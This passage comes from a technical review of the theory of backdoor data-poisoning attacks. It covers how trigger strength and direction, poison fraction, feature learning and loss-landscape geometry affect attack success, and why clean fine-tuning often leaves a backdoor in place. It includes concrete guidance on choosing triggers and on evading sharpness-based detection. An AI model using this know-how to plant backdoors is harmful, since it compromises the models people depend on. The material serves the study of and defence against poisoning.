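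For Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, *h* depends only on the ratio of the trigger's strength to the standard deviation along its direction. With α = 4, *h* is 32% if the standard deviation is 1, 4.6% if it is ½, and 0.006% if it is ¼. Among triggers of equal strength, the one along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue therefore has the least overlap. The full proof is in an earlier version of the paper (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023). The proof compares the bounds for different directions, not the risks themselves, so strictly it identifies the trigger with the best guarantee.

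The trigger strength an attack needs grows slowly with the amount of data. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as *n* grows, both risks stay within a constant factor of a clean model's risk. Since a clean model improves with more data, the overlap has to shrink. For Gaussian data and a fixed π, α² must be of the order of the smallest variance times ln *n*. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln *n*, so the trigger has to become about 41% stronger.

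If the data have no variance in some direction, *h* is zero for every positive α, and the theorem allows an arbitrarily weak trigger. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why invisible triggers can work. They also prove a similar result for generative models. In a translation experiment, the trigger word "Brunson" made the attacker's chosen word appear in over 96% of outputs.

"Arbitrarily weak" describes a limit, though, and Peinemann and colleagues object that this definition of success allows any constant factor, however large, so a "successful" attack may still have a high risk on triggered inputs. With a very weak trigger, the model must also separate points that are very close together. A linear model can do that only with a large weight along the trigger, and most training methods penalise large weights.

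Wang and colleagues also left open whether an attack can succeed as π shrinks towards zero. Peinemann and colleagues showed that it can, with an attack that uses a single poisoned example.

The experiments agree with the theory. In one, Wang and colleagues drew 100 points from two Gaussian classes in the plane, poisoned 20% of them, and tried triggers at five angles. Error on triggered inputs was lowest for the trigger perpendicular to the line between the class means. That direction had the least variance, but it was also unrelated to the difference between the classes, so either property could explain the result.

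In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and π was 5%. As the patch's pixel value increased from 1 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, the attack success rate on a deep network rose from 51% to 99%, and clean accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

### Choosing the strength of a training trigger

Wang and colleagues use the same trigger strength in training and at test time. Flynn and colleagues separate the two, because an attacker can often edit training images freely but can only put a sticker of limited size on a real stop sign. They keep the test-time trigger fixed, vary the strength of the training trigger, and ask whether a stronger training trigger is always better.

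Their data come from two Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ. Let speed limits have the label +1 and the mean μ, and let stop signs have the label −1 and the mean −μ. The attacker takes a share π of the whole training set, all of it stop signs, adds α*v* to each and changes the label to +1. The owner then finds the weights *w* that minimise

average of *L*(*y* *w*·*x*) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²,

where *y* is the label and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The loss *L*(*t*) can be the squared loss ½(1 − *t*)², the logistic loss log(1 + *e*^(−*t*)), or another convex loss.

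When *n* grows while *d* stays fixed, as in classical statistics, random errors in the weights disappear. Flynn and colleagues let *d* and *n* grow together at a constant ratio, so these errors remain, as they do for images with thousands of pixels. They also assume that the trigger is nearly perpendicular to μ, as a random direction typically is.

Two numbers then describe most of what the model has learned. The clean alignment *a* = μ·*w* is the average score of a speed limit sign, and −*a* is the average score of a stop sign. The trigger alignment *b* = *v*·*w* is how much a trigger of strength 1 adds to any score. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a class and *s* is the strength of the test-time trigger,

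clean accuracy = Φ(*a*/σ),

attack success rate = Φ((*sb* − *a*)/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *z*. The attack succeeds on most stop signs when *sb* is larger than *a*.

### Why attack success peaks

Flynn and colleagues prove that *b* first rises with the strength α of the training trigger and then falls. Under the squared loss, it has the form

*b*(α) = *A*α / (*B* + *K*α²),

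where *A*, *B* and *K* do not depend on α. For small α the numerator dominates and *b* grows in proportion to α. For large α the denominator dominates and *b* shrinks like 1/α. The peak is at α² = *B*/*K*.

The squared loss explains both ends of this curve. A poisoned stop sign has an average score of α*b* − *a*, and the loss is lowest when that score is 1, which requires *b* = (1 + *a*)/α. If the training trigger is very strong, a small *b* is enough. A very weak trigger would need a large *b*, which adds to the penalty and makes the scores of clean inputs vary more. The few poisoned examples reduce the loss too little to offset these effects.

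Other convex losses have a peak for a slightly different reason. The logistic loss is almost zero for examples the model classifies correctly by a wide margin. Poisoned examples with a very strong trigger quickly reach that point and then hardly influence the weights. Flynn and colleagues show that *b* shrinks at least as fast as a constant times (log α)/α.

The location of the peak is easy to calculate when *n* is much larger than *d* and the data vary equally in all directions (Σ is the identity matrix). If *m* is the length of μ, the squared loss gives

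α² = (1 + λ)(1 + λ + *m*²) / (π [1 + λ + (1 − π)*m*²]).

With λ = 0.1, *m* = 1 and π = 0.05, this is

α² = (1.1 × 2.1) / (0.05 × 2.05) = 22.5,

so *b* peaks at α ≈ 4.7. With π = 0.01, α² is 110.5 and the peak is at α ≈ 10.5. An attacker who controls fewer examples needs a stronger trigger in each, roughly in proportion to 1/√π.

For π = 0.05, the trigger alignment is 0.15α/(2.31 + 0.1025α²). The table gives the attack success rate calculated from this and the corresponding formula for *a*, both when the test-time trigger has a fixed strength of 5 and when it is as strong as the training trigger.

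| Training trigger α | Trigger alignment *b* | Clean alignment *a* | Success, test trigger fixed at 5 | Success, test trigger equal to α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.062 | 0.430 | 39% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.434 | 60% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.154 | 0.447 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.119 | 0.457 | 62% | 94% |
| 20 | 0.069 | 0.462 | 40% | 98% |

The peak appears only when the test-time trigger stays fixed. If it grows with the training trigger, its effect on the score is α*b*, which rises and levels off. A simpler forerunner of this model, Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, gives the trigger the same strength in training and testing. Its two classes differ only in their labels, and without a penalty on the weights, a triggered input has an average score of

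2α²π / (1 + α²π),

which rises steadily towards 2 and has no peak. Wang and colleagues' finding that stronger triggers work better therefore does not contradict the peak. Peinemann and colleagues' attacker avoids it too, by amplifying the trigger at test time as much as necessary.

Flynn and colleagues show that adding more poisoned examples (raising π) increases *b* when the strength α is small but can reduce it when α is extremely large. In the example with π = 0.05, the reduction occurs only above α ≈ 49. A higher π always reduces the clean alignment.

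### Why clean accuracy rises

A poisoned stop sign with a very weak trigger is almost the same as a stop sign with the wrong label. During training, it pulls the weights away from the direction that separates the two kinds of sign. If the trigger is strong, a weight along *v* can account for the wrong label instead, and the poisoned examples interfere less with the rest of the model. The clean alignment *a* therefore rises with the trigger strength α.

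A higher *a* does not automatically mean higher accuracy. Multiplying all the weights by two doubles every score but changes no label. When μ and *v* are eigenvectors of Σ, with variances *p* and *q* along them, Flynn and colleagues split the variance of the scores into three parts:

σ² = *pa*²/*m*² + *qb*² + ζ.

The last part, ζ, comes from random errors in the weights and grows with *d*/*n*. If *n* is much larger than *d*, ζ is close to zero. The trigger's part, *qb*², also vanishes when α is large. When both are negligible, σ is proportional to *a*, so the ratio *a*/σ, which determines clean accuracy, does not depend on *a*. With limited data, ζ remains in the sum, so the ratio improves as *a* grows.

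For two classes of CIFAR-10 images, where *d*/*n* is about 0.32, Flynn and colleagues calculated that ζ makes up about 20% of σ². Nearly all the rest comes from the difference between the classes, and the terms that involve the trigger contribute less than 0.5%. A theory without *d*/*n* would not explain why clean accuracy rises.

At test time, when *sb* is larger than *a*, more of the same noise (a larger σ) lowers the attack success rate because it leaves more triggered stop signs on the correct side of the boundary.

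### Why low-variance directions are the most dangerous

Under the squared loss, the trigger's direction affects *b* only through the quantity

*v*·(λ*I* + τΣ)⁻¹*v*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and τ is a number that equals 1 when *n* is much larger than *d*. For an eigenvector with variance *q*, this is 1/(λ + τ*q*). It is largest for the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and for any given α that direction produces the largest *b*. Flynn and colleagues and Wang and colleagues thus reach the same answer by different routes.

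The reason is again that a weight along the trigger makes clean scores vary by an extra *qb*², which increases the loss. When *q* is small, the model can have a large *b* and still perform almost as well on clean data.

Low variance also makes the best training trigger weaker. If the variance along *v* in the worked example drops from 1 to 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the peak moves from α ≈ 4.7 to α ≈ 2.0, and the alignment at the peak rises from 0.15 to 0.36.

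A penalty on large weights can make a very weak trigger fail, even in a direction the data do not use. Suppose the variance along *v* is exactly zero, λ and π stay at 0.1 and 0.05, and the trigger has strength 0.1 in both training and testing. By the formula, the trigger moves the average score of a stop sign from −0.429 to only −0.422, so the attack fails. The claim that any strength is enough in an unused direction therefore holds only for models whose error on the poisoned mixture goes to zero as the data grow, and this excludes a linear model with a fixed penalty.

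### Tests on photographs

Real images are not Gaussian and deep networks are not linear, so Flynn and colleagues tested both assumptions. They used the airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10, about 9,600 training images with 3,072 numbers each. The trigger was a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the top left corner, π was 5%, and the poisoned images were airplanes relabeled "automobile". They tried 20 trigger strengths from 0 to 1.5 in training and kept the strength at 0.5 in testing. A strength of 0.5 changes each of the patch's twelve numbers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged the results over 25 runs.

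The first model was logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss. As the training trigger got stronger, clean accuracy rose, and attack success peaked and then fell. To test how much the Gaussian assumption mattered, Flynn and colleagues also generated artificial data with the same means and covariance as the photographs. The results for the photographs and the artificial data were close to each other and to the theoretical curves. For this linear model, the means and covariance were nearly enough to predict how the attack would behave.

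The second model was ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. Its clean accuracy also rose, and its attack success rate also had a peak. In a further test, Flynn and colleagues replaced the corner patch with triggers along 20 eigenvectors, from the smallest eigenvalues to the largest, all with strength 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack worked best in low-variance directions. All 20 triggers had the same strength and π, so this test is better evidence for the role of direction than a comparison between attacks that differ in several ways.

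The first premise of the geometric explanation, that high dimension leaves room for a trigger, holds up if it is modified to include directions in which clean data vary. The covariance of the clean data helps predict which of several equally strong triggers will do the most damage.

High dimension can give the attacker more low-variance directions, but when *n* grows more slowly than *d*, it also adds noise that makes the attack less reliable. An attacker who can use only a small trigger at test time, such as a sticker on the road, may weaken the attack by making the training trigger too strong.

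The evidence for deep networks comes from one architecture and two classes of images. The proofs cover only linear scores, so they don't apply even to a model as small as Seddik and Seddik's quadratic neuron.

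## How non-linear feature learning lowers the cost of an attack

Linear models can contain backdoors, as the two-weight classifier and the logistic regression of Flynn and colleagues did. But Seddik and Seddik show that when poisoned examples are rare, a model with a suitable non-linear feature responds to a much weaker trigger than a linear model does.

### Lazy training and feature learning

A network with one hidden layer computes a score of the form

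*f*(*x*) = *a*₁φ(*u*₁·*x*) + *a*₂φ(*u*₂·*x*) + …,

where φ is the non-linear function. Each φ(*uⱼ*·*x*) is a feature, a number that measures how strongly some pattern of pixels is present. The vector *uⱼ* determines the pattern, and the weight *aⱼ* determines how much it counts.

In lazy training, the vectors *uⱼ* stay almost at their random starting values, and training in effect only reweights the features. Extremely wide networks can behave this way because small changes to their many weights add up, so no single weight has to change much. In feature learning, or the rich regime, the vectors *uⱼ* turn towards patterns that reduce the loss. A neuron that initially measures a random mixture of pixels can then become a detector for yellow stickers.

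A lazy network can still have a curved decision boundary, because its frozen features are curved functions of the input.

Seddik and Seddik compare two versions of their quadratic neuron, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + (β/2)(*u*·*x*)² + *c*. In the linear version, β is zero. In the feature-learning version, *u* points in the direction that best separates the trigger from the ordinary variation in the data, and training sets *w*, β and *c*. The linear version represents lazy training because a random frozen *u* in *d* dimensions has a cosine of only about 1/√*d* with the trigger, so the trigger would hardly change the squared term.

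### Three clusters of road signs

The attacker again wants stop signs to pass for speed limits. Stop signs now have the label +1 and speed limits −1. The poisoned training data form three clusters:

| Cluster | Share of the data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Speed limits | ½ | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned stop signs | π/2 | μ + α*v* | −1 |

Here π is the poisoned share of the stop signs, not of the whole training set. Each cluster is Gaussian with the same covariance Σ. The owner minimises the average squared difference between score and label, over enough examples that sampling error can be ignored.

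The problem becomes simpler if every direction is measured in standard deviations of the data within a class. Two lengths then matter:

*S* = √(μ·Σ⁻¹μ) and *T* = √(*v*·Σ⁻¹*v*).

*S* is the distance, in standard deviations, from the midpoint between the classes to the centre of either one. The best clean classifier has accuracy Φ(*S*), which is 93.3% for *S* = 1.5. *T* is the length of a trigger of strength 1, so a trigger of strength α moves an input by *A* = α*T* standard deviations. The trigger is assumed to be perpendicular, in these units, to the difference between the classes, so it has no effect on a clean model.

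If *v* is an eigenvector of Σ with variance *q*, then *T* = 1/√*q*, so *T* is large in low-variance directions and a weak trigger has more effect there. Seddik and Seddik write in their commentary that high-variance directions are easier for the attacker to exploit, but their formula is consistent with Flynn and colleagues' claim that low-variance directions are the most dangerous.

### How poisoned data switch on a detector

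Without poisoning, the best value of β is zero and the neuron is a linear classifier. The average score of a stop sign is *S*²/(1 + *S*²), or 0.69 for *S* = 1.5. A poisoned stop sign would get the same average score, because the clean model ignores the trigger, but its label is −1. The gap between score and label is

*G* = 1 + *S*²/(1 + *S*²) = (1 + 2*S*²)/(1 + *S*²),

which is 1.69 in the example.

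Let *t* be an input's position along the trigger direction, in standard deviations. Clean inputs have an average *t* of 0 and poisoned inputs an average of *A*. Suppose the model may now use one extra feature, unrelated to what it already uses on clean data. For small π, least squares gives that feature the weight

(average of error × feature) / (variance of feature),

where the error is the label minus the current score, and the feature is measured from its clean average. Clean examples contribute nothing to the numerator, because their errors are unrelated to *t*. Poisoned examples make up a share π/2 of the data and have an average error of −*G*.

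In the linear version, the extra feature is *t* itself, with variance 1. Its weight is −½π*GA*. A triggered stop sign has *t* ≈ *A*, so its score changes by

−½π*GA*².

The trigger's strength, *A*, raises the weight during training and is multiplied by that weight at test time, so the trigger's effect grows as *A*². The strength required for a given effect is proportional to π^(−1/2). With a hundredth of the poisoned examples, for instance, the trigger has to be ten times stronger.

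In the feature-learning version, the model can also use ½*t*². On clean data this feature has variance ½, and on poisoned data its average is higher by ½*A*². The same calculation gives

β = −½π*GA*²,

and the squared term changes the score of a triggered stop sign by

(β/2)*A*² = −¼π*GA*⁴.

The required trigger strength *A* is proportional to π^(−1/4), so with a hundredth of the poisoned examples, a trigger about 3.2 times stronger is enough.

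The squared term contributes *A*²/2 times as much as the linear one, so it is the larger of the two once the trigger moves inputs by more than about 1.4 standard deviations. The squared term is the detector. It hardly affects clean inputs, because their *t*² is small, but it pushes inputs with a large *t*² towards "speed limit". Because squaring removes the sign, the opposite pattern, −α*v*, would also activate it.

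### How much the attacker saves

These changes cannot grow forever. Once triggered stop signs have an average score of −1, a stronger response would only increase the loss. Seddik and Seddik derive the full curves for small π. Without the squared term,

attack success rate = Φ( −*S* + [(1 + 2*S*²)/*S*] · *E*/(*E* + 2) ), with *E* = πα²*T*²,

and with it,

attack success rate = Φ( −*S* + [(1 + 2*S*²)/*S*] · *Q*/(*Q* + 4) ), with *Q* = πα⁴*T*⁴.

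With *S* = 1.5, *T* = 1 and a target of 90%, the attacker needs −1.5 + 3.67 × fraction = 1.28, because Φ(1.28) is 0.9. The fraction must therefore be 0.759, which requires *E* = 6.29 in the linear version and *Q* = 12.6 in the feature-learning version. The corresponding strengths are √(6.29/π) and (12.6/π)^(1/4).

| Poison fraction π | Strength without feature learning | Strength with feature learning | Ratio |
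|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 79 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 19 | 13 |

At π = 0.01, the small-π formula somewhat underestimates the strength the attacker needs. The exact equations give about 8 with feature learning, which is still a third of the strength needed in the linear version. The exact value is higher than the formula's because the detector amplifies the ordinary variation in *t* and makes the scores of triggered signs less predictable.

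An auditor who assumed a linear model would therefore look for triggers far stronger than an attacker needs. Seddik and Seddik suggest that their result explains why poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents. But if that number stays constant as the training set grows, the poisoned fraction π falls, and the required trigger strength still rises, though more slowly.

Both versions have the same ceiling. Even when the average score of triggered stop signs reaches −1, the individual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of *S*/(1 + *S*²), so some remain positive. For small π the attack success rate can therefore never exceed

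Φ((1 + *S*²)/*S*),

which is 98.5% for *S* = 1.5. The expression in brackets is smallest at *S* = 1, where it equals 2, so the ceiling is never below 97.7%. Feature learning lets the attacker approach it with a weaker trigger but does not raise it.

Success levels off here, whereas Flynn and colleagues found that it peaked and then declined, because this trigger has the same strength in training and at test time. If the test-time trigger stayed fixed while the training trigger grew, the detector would become less effective here too. For large α, β shrinks like 1/α², faster than a linear model's response, which shrinks like 1/α.

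### What happens to clean accuracy

In both versions, clean accuracy differs from Φ(*S*) only by order π². The poisoned data contain more examples labelled "speed limit", so the boundary moves slightly towards the stop signs. The model then misclassifies slightly more stop signs but correctly classifies about as many additional speed limits, so average accuracy stays almost the same.

Seddik and Seddik's conclusion that a defender has no first-order signature to detect is true of average accuracy, but not of accuracy on each class. By their derivation, with *S* = 1.5 and π = 0.01, accuracy on stop signs falls by about 0.28 percentage points and accuracy on speed limits rises by the same amount. To notice this change, a defender would need a large test set and a clean model for comparison. The change comes only from the altered balance of labels, so a defender could not learn anything about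 the trigger from it.

### Whether training finds the trigger

The calculation assumes that *u* already points at the trigger. Once *u* is fixed, training only solves a convex problem, so the "feature-learning" version does not learn a feature. The result therefore shows only that a feature aligned with the trigger makes the attack easier, whether training finds that feature or someone supplies it.

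To check that training would find it, Seddik and Seddik also trained *u* by gradient descent, with *S* = 1.5 and π = 0.1. The cosine between the learned direction and the trigger, in rescaled units, was 0.95 for a trigger of four standard deviations and 0.64 for one of sixteen. Training did not maximise the attack success rate, but the rate was within three percentage points of the highest that any direction could achieve.

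A feature that is only partly aligned can still make the attack easier. Seddik and Seddik calculate that the squared term gives the attacker the easier route when the cosine is above roughly π^(1/4), which is 0.32 for π = 0.01 and 0.1 for π = 0.0001. A random direction in 784 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.036, which is below both thresholds.

However, the check used a much larger π than a stealthy attacker would, and it averaged over the whole distribution instead of a finite training set. With only a few poisoned examples among many clean ones, random variation could hide the signal that turns *u* towards the trigger.

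### Experiments on three image sets

Seddik and Seddik tested the two scaling laws on pairs of classes from three standard image sets: threes and eights from MNIST (handwritten digits), pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They calculated the means and covariance of each pair, then trained the neuron on 10,000 artificial points drawn from Gaussian clusters with those statistics, rather than on the images themselves. They placed the trigger along the direction of highest variance, where their formula makes an attack hardest, and gave the neuron the matching *u*.

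For values of π from 1% to 36%, they searched for the trigger strength that gave an attack success rate of 60% or 90%. This strength scaled roughly as π^(−1/4) with the squared term and π^(−1/2) without it, as the theory predicts. The table shows their results for π = 1% and α = 3, including those on a purely synthetic data set.

| Data | Attack success, feature learning | Attack success, linear | Clean accuracy, feature learning | Clean accuracy, linear |
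|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30% | 14% | 93% | 93% |
| MNIST | 99% | 28% | 97% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99% | 10% | 97% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 28% | 72% | 66% |

The differences in attack success are large, but so are some of the differences in clean accuracy. According to the theory, the two versions should be almost equally accurate on clean data, as they are on the synthetic set. On MNIST, their clean accuracy differs by 12 percentage points, so the two models must differ in something besides the trigger detector. The synthetic set gives a cleaner comparison, and the advantage is smaller there.

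Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network in both the lazy and the rich regime. On all four data sets, the rich network needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction they tried. This is the most direct evidence that feature learning matters in models larger than a single neuron. However, they do not describe the network's architecture or report how fast the required trigger strength rises as π falls, so the comparison supports the direction of the effect more than the exact exponents.

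### Earlier work on kernels

Earlier theories of backdoors in neural networks relied on kernels. A kernel *K*(*x*, *x*′) measures how strongly training on the input *x* influences the prediction for *x*′. The neural tangent kernel of a network is the dot product of two lists, one giving how much a change in each weight would affect the score of *x* and the other giving the same for *x*′. In an infinitely wide network, this kernel stays constant during training, which is the extreme case of lazy training.

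*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) uses this kernel to design poisoned images. The attack trains a network on clean data, computes its kernel, and adjusts the poisoned images until the kernel predicts that triggered test images will get the attacker's label. Hayase and Oh tested it on a network that distinguishes trucks from deer, with faint vertical stripes as the trigger. Ten designed images gave an attack success rate of 72%, compared with 21% for ten ordinary poisoned images. Thirty designed images gave 91%, about the same as 300 ordinary ones.

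The attack depended on features that the network had already learned. The ten images achieved only 11% when Hayase and Oh computed the kernel from the network's random starting weights, and 23% when they used the kernel of an infinitely wide network. Both sets of images worked on the kernels they were designed for, so the lazy models were also easy to backdoor, but these models poorly described how the real network trained.

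Hayase and Oh also tested whether every kernel is this vulnerable by comparing the neural tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, whose influence falls off quickly with distance. One poisoned image backdoored the neural tangent kernel with 100% success on the training images, while ten poisoned images achieved only 11% success on the Laplace kernel. Clean accuracy was 93% for both.

Hayase and Oh show why with a small example. They placed clean points along two parallel lines, one for each label, and made the trigger a step in a third dimension. They then added one poisoned point near the middle of one line. Under the Laplace kernel, the trigger worked on only one test point, because the poisoned point had almost no influence further along the line. Under the neural tangent kernel, the trigger worked on every test point.

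Both kernels produce non-linear models, so a curved boundary alone does not make a model easy to backdoor. The model also has to generalise the attacker's rule from a few poisoned examples to very different inputs with the same trigger. A linear model does this automatically, because a weight along the trigger affects every input equally. A model with the Laplace kernel can bend its boundary around a single poisoned point, which makes it safer than a linear model against this attack.

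An attacker also needs the opposite property, that poisoned examples do not change predictions on clean data. In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that an attack is effective when adding the poisoned data hardly changes predictions for the original data, provided the two sets are far apart. They derived this hypothesis from kernel models and found support for it in experiments with deep networks. As Wang and colleagues point out, the hypothesis does not quantify how effective a given attack will be.

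A trigger detector can meet both conditions because it responds to distant inputs that share the trigger but hardly at all to clean ones. Kernel theories with fixed features do not explain how a network learns such a detector.

### A race between the trigger and the class features

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) studies a two-layer network that learns its feature detectors by gradient descent. In the paper's model, an image consists of separate patches, and the network applies the same detectors to each one. One patch contains one of *K* patterns that reveal the class, and the others contain noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger.

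Li and Liu compare training to a race between the trigger and the class patterns. A detector that already responds slightly to a pattern gets larger updates from it, so the response reinforces itself. For a trigger of length α, the response *r* initially grows at a rate proportional to πα²*r*², where π is now the poisoned share of the whole training set. It starts at about σ₀α, where σ₀ is the size of the random starting weights. The time needed to learn the trigger is therefore of the order

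1/(πσ₀α³).

Each class pattern has length 1 and appears in a share 1/*K* of the images, so the network needs time on the order of *K*/σ₀ to learn it. The network learns the trigger first if α³ is much larger than 1/(π*K*). When the class has more patterns, each one is rarer, so a weaker trigger is enough.

The formal theorem uses the slightly stricter condition that α² is much larger than 1/(π*K*), and assumes that the trigger is perpendicular to all class patterns and the network is heavily overparameterised. With high probability, training on poisoned data then gives the network high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, whereas training on clean data leaves the attack success rate low.

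This condition lets α grow as π^(−1/2), the same rate as in Seddik and Seddik's linear version, even though the network learns its features. The two results do not conflict, because Li and Liu prove only that such a trigger is strong enough, and a weaker one might also work. But their theorem does not support π^(−1/4) as a general law of feature learning.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and π = 5%, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean images during the first five passes through the data, as the race predicts. On MNIST, Li and Liu varied both the size of the training set and π. With 4,000 images, the attack needed π = 4% for a success rate above 95%. With 10,000 images, 2% was enough, but with 2,000 images, even 10% gave a success rate of only 69%.

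Li and Liu's condition depends on π but not on *n*, so it does not explain why a smaller π is enough when the training set is larger. Longer training may be part of the reason. For the same number of passes through the data, a larger set means more updates, which gives the network more time to learn a rare trigger.

### What a single neuron cannot show

The exponent −1/4 comes from the square in Seddik and Seddik's neuron. By the same calculation, a feature that grows like *t*³ would change the score in proportion to π*A*⁶, so the required strength would rise only as π^(−1/6).

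A threshold on *t* would let an attacker use an even weaker trigger. In the example with *S* = 1.5, *T* = 1 and a target of 90%, an ideal classifier that always picks the more probable label needs a trigger of strength about 6 at π = 0.0001, compared with 19 for the quadratic neuron. As π falls further, the required strength grows only like the square root of ln(1/π), in line with Wang and colleagues' result for models that can fit the poisoned data well. A deep network can build thresholds out of many neurons, so attacking one may take a weaker trigger than the quadratic neuron suggests.

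Deep networks seem to represent triggers in a similar way. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, when the trigger is known, a direction representing it is easy to find inside these image networks. Editing the weights to stop them using this direction removed the backdoor with minimal effect on clean accuracy. The direction is therefore a plausible counterpart to the neuron's *u*, but this result does not establish how the required strength depends on π.

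The second premise of the geometric explanation therefore holds in a limited form. Non-linearity is not necessary for a backdoor, and the Laplace kernel shows that it does not guarantee an easy one. It makes the attack easier when the model has or can learn a feature that separates triggered inputs from clean ones and works across many different inputs. A single neuron with two Gaussian classes and unlimited data cannot show how reliably a deep network learns such a feature from a few poisoned examples while using the same weights to learn thousands of other features.

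## What non-convexity explains and what it does not

The last premise of the geometric explanation is that non-convexity produces many solutions that agree on clean data but differ on triggered data. Writers often merge this premise with two other claims, that training can end at a backdoored solution and that later training on clean data will not move the network away from it. Each of the three claims can be true without the others, and only the claim about later training depends much on non-convexity.

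### Many solutions in a convex landscape

The two-weight classifier, whose clean inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), already has many solutions. With the labels written as +1 and −1, a loss that adds up the squared differences between score and label comes to

2(*w*₁ − 1)².

The second weight does not appear in the loss, so every pair (1, *w*₂) has zero loss. Plotted against the two weights, the loss forms a straight trough with a level floor. It is convex and has no separate valleys, yet the harmless classifier (1, 0) and the backdoored one (1, 1) both lie on the floor. Both are solutions because the second weight is free to vary, not because of non-convexity.

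Now let the attacker add the poisoned input (−1, 2) with the label +1. The loss becomes

2(*w*₁ − 1)² + (2*w*₂ − *w*₁ − 1)²,

which is strictly convex and has a single lowest point, at (1, 1). Poisoning has turned a problem with infinitely many solutions into a problem with one, and that one has the backdoor. Cryptographers have also hidden undetectable backdoors in random-feature models, whose training is convex.

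Non-convexity does contribute, because the loss can rise along the straight line between two solutions. If the loss were convex, every point on that line would also be a solution.

### The volume of a minimum

According to the volume hypothesis, gradient descent mostly ends in low-loss regions that fill a large share of the weight space. A region that is 1% wider than another in each of a million directions has about 10⁴³²¹ times the volume. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) offered this hypothesis as a reason why trained networks usually do well on new data, and compared the volumes of good and bad minima for networks trained on photographs of house numbers.

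Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, extended the comparison to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. To measure a minimum, they start at the trained weights, move in a straight line in a random direction until the training loss exceeds 0.1, and record the distance *r*. They repeat this for *K* = 500 directions. For a network with *N* weights, the estimated volume is

*V* = *B* · (*r*₁ᴺ + … + *r*_Kᴺ) / *K*,

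where *B* is the volume of a ball of radius one in *N* dimensions.

They trained some networks on a base set of 6,000 digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and others on the same images plus extra ones with wrong labels. Both kinds of network fit the base set, so both are minima of its landscape, but the networks trained with wrong labels did worse on new images and had much smaller volumes. Extra images amounting to about 3% of the base set were enough to noticeably reduce the volume, although a few CIFAR-10 runs with so little poison showed no reduction.

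The estimate is crude because straight lines miss any part of a region they can't reach without leaving it, and because raising the distances to the power *N* makes the result depend mostly on the longest of the 500. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, show that this kind of estimate is very probably millions of orders of magnitude too small. They sample flat directions more often and correct for the uneven sampling. They also define the region differently, as the weights whose predictions stay close to those of the trained network.

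With this method, they compared an ordinary network of 3.4 million weights with one also trained to make mistakes on a separate set of images. The second network again had the smaller volume, even when they measured it on images from outside that set. But for much of training it had the larger volume, and it fell below the ordinary network only after about 30,000 steps.

If backdoors behave like wrong labels, then backdoored solutions exist in the clean loss landscape but fill so little of it that clean training would hardly ever find one by chance. Once the data are poisoned, a model that ignores the trigger gets every poisoned example wrong, so its loss is no longer close to zero, and the solutions that still have near-zero loss are those that contain the attacker's rule. The landscape therefore allows backdoored solutions, but training finds one because the data are poisoned. Li and Liu's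 theorem fits this account. They prove that their network, trained on poisoned data from random starting weights, acquires the backdoor with high probability, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on luck.

But extending the result from wrong labels to triggers is an inference. Each wrongly labelled image is a separate exception for the network to memorise, whereas a single trigger detector works for every poisoned image and may reduce the volume far less. In the two-weight example it does not reduce the volume at all, because the same trough surrounds (1, 0) and (1, 1), so any volume measured on the clean inputs is identical for both. Scherlis and Belrose found similar directions, along which the weights can change without effect, in a real data set of digits, where several pixels are blank in every validation image and the weights attached to them have no effect.

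### Looking for backdoors in the landscape

Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect backdoors, but a small volume is weak evidence on its own. Fan and colleagues found that networks trained on more *correctly* labelled images also have smaller volumes in the landscape of a small data set, and those networks generalise much better. Mislabelled images shrink the volume more than the same number of correctly labelled ones, but a defender with one finished model does not know what volume to expect.

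Other proposals concern the shape of the loss landscape. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reconstructs a suspected backdoor feature in models that link images with text. The loss around that feature formed a smooth bowl in backdoored models but was irregular in benign ones. The axes of this landscape are the coordinates of the feature, so the result provides little evidence about non-convexity in the weights.

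In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn by trial and error to control simulated robots and similar systems. They measured sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Sharpness varied over a range more than seven times as wide during training with a backdoor attack as during ordinary training, and they propose abnormal sharpness as a sign of a backdoor. But an attacker who expects such a test can train for low sharpness, and some image attacks already do this.

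### Why clean retraining can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small data set. It is the obvious repair for a backdoor when the owner has some clean data, but it often fails. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) studied why in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, using a CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger. They fine-tuned it for 100 passes over a clean sample one twentieth the size of the original training set, and the attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

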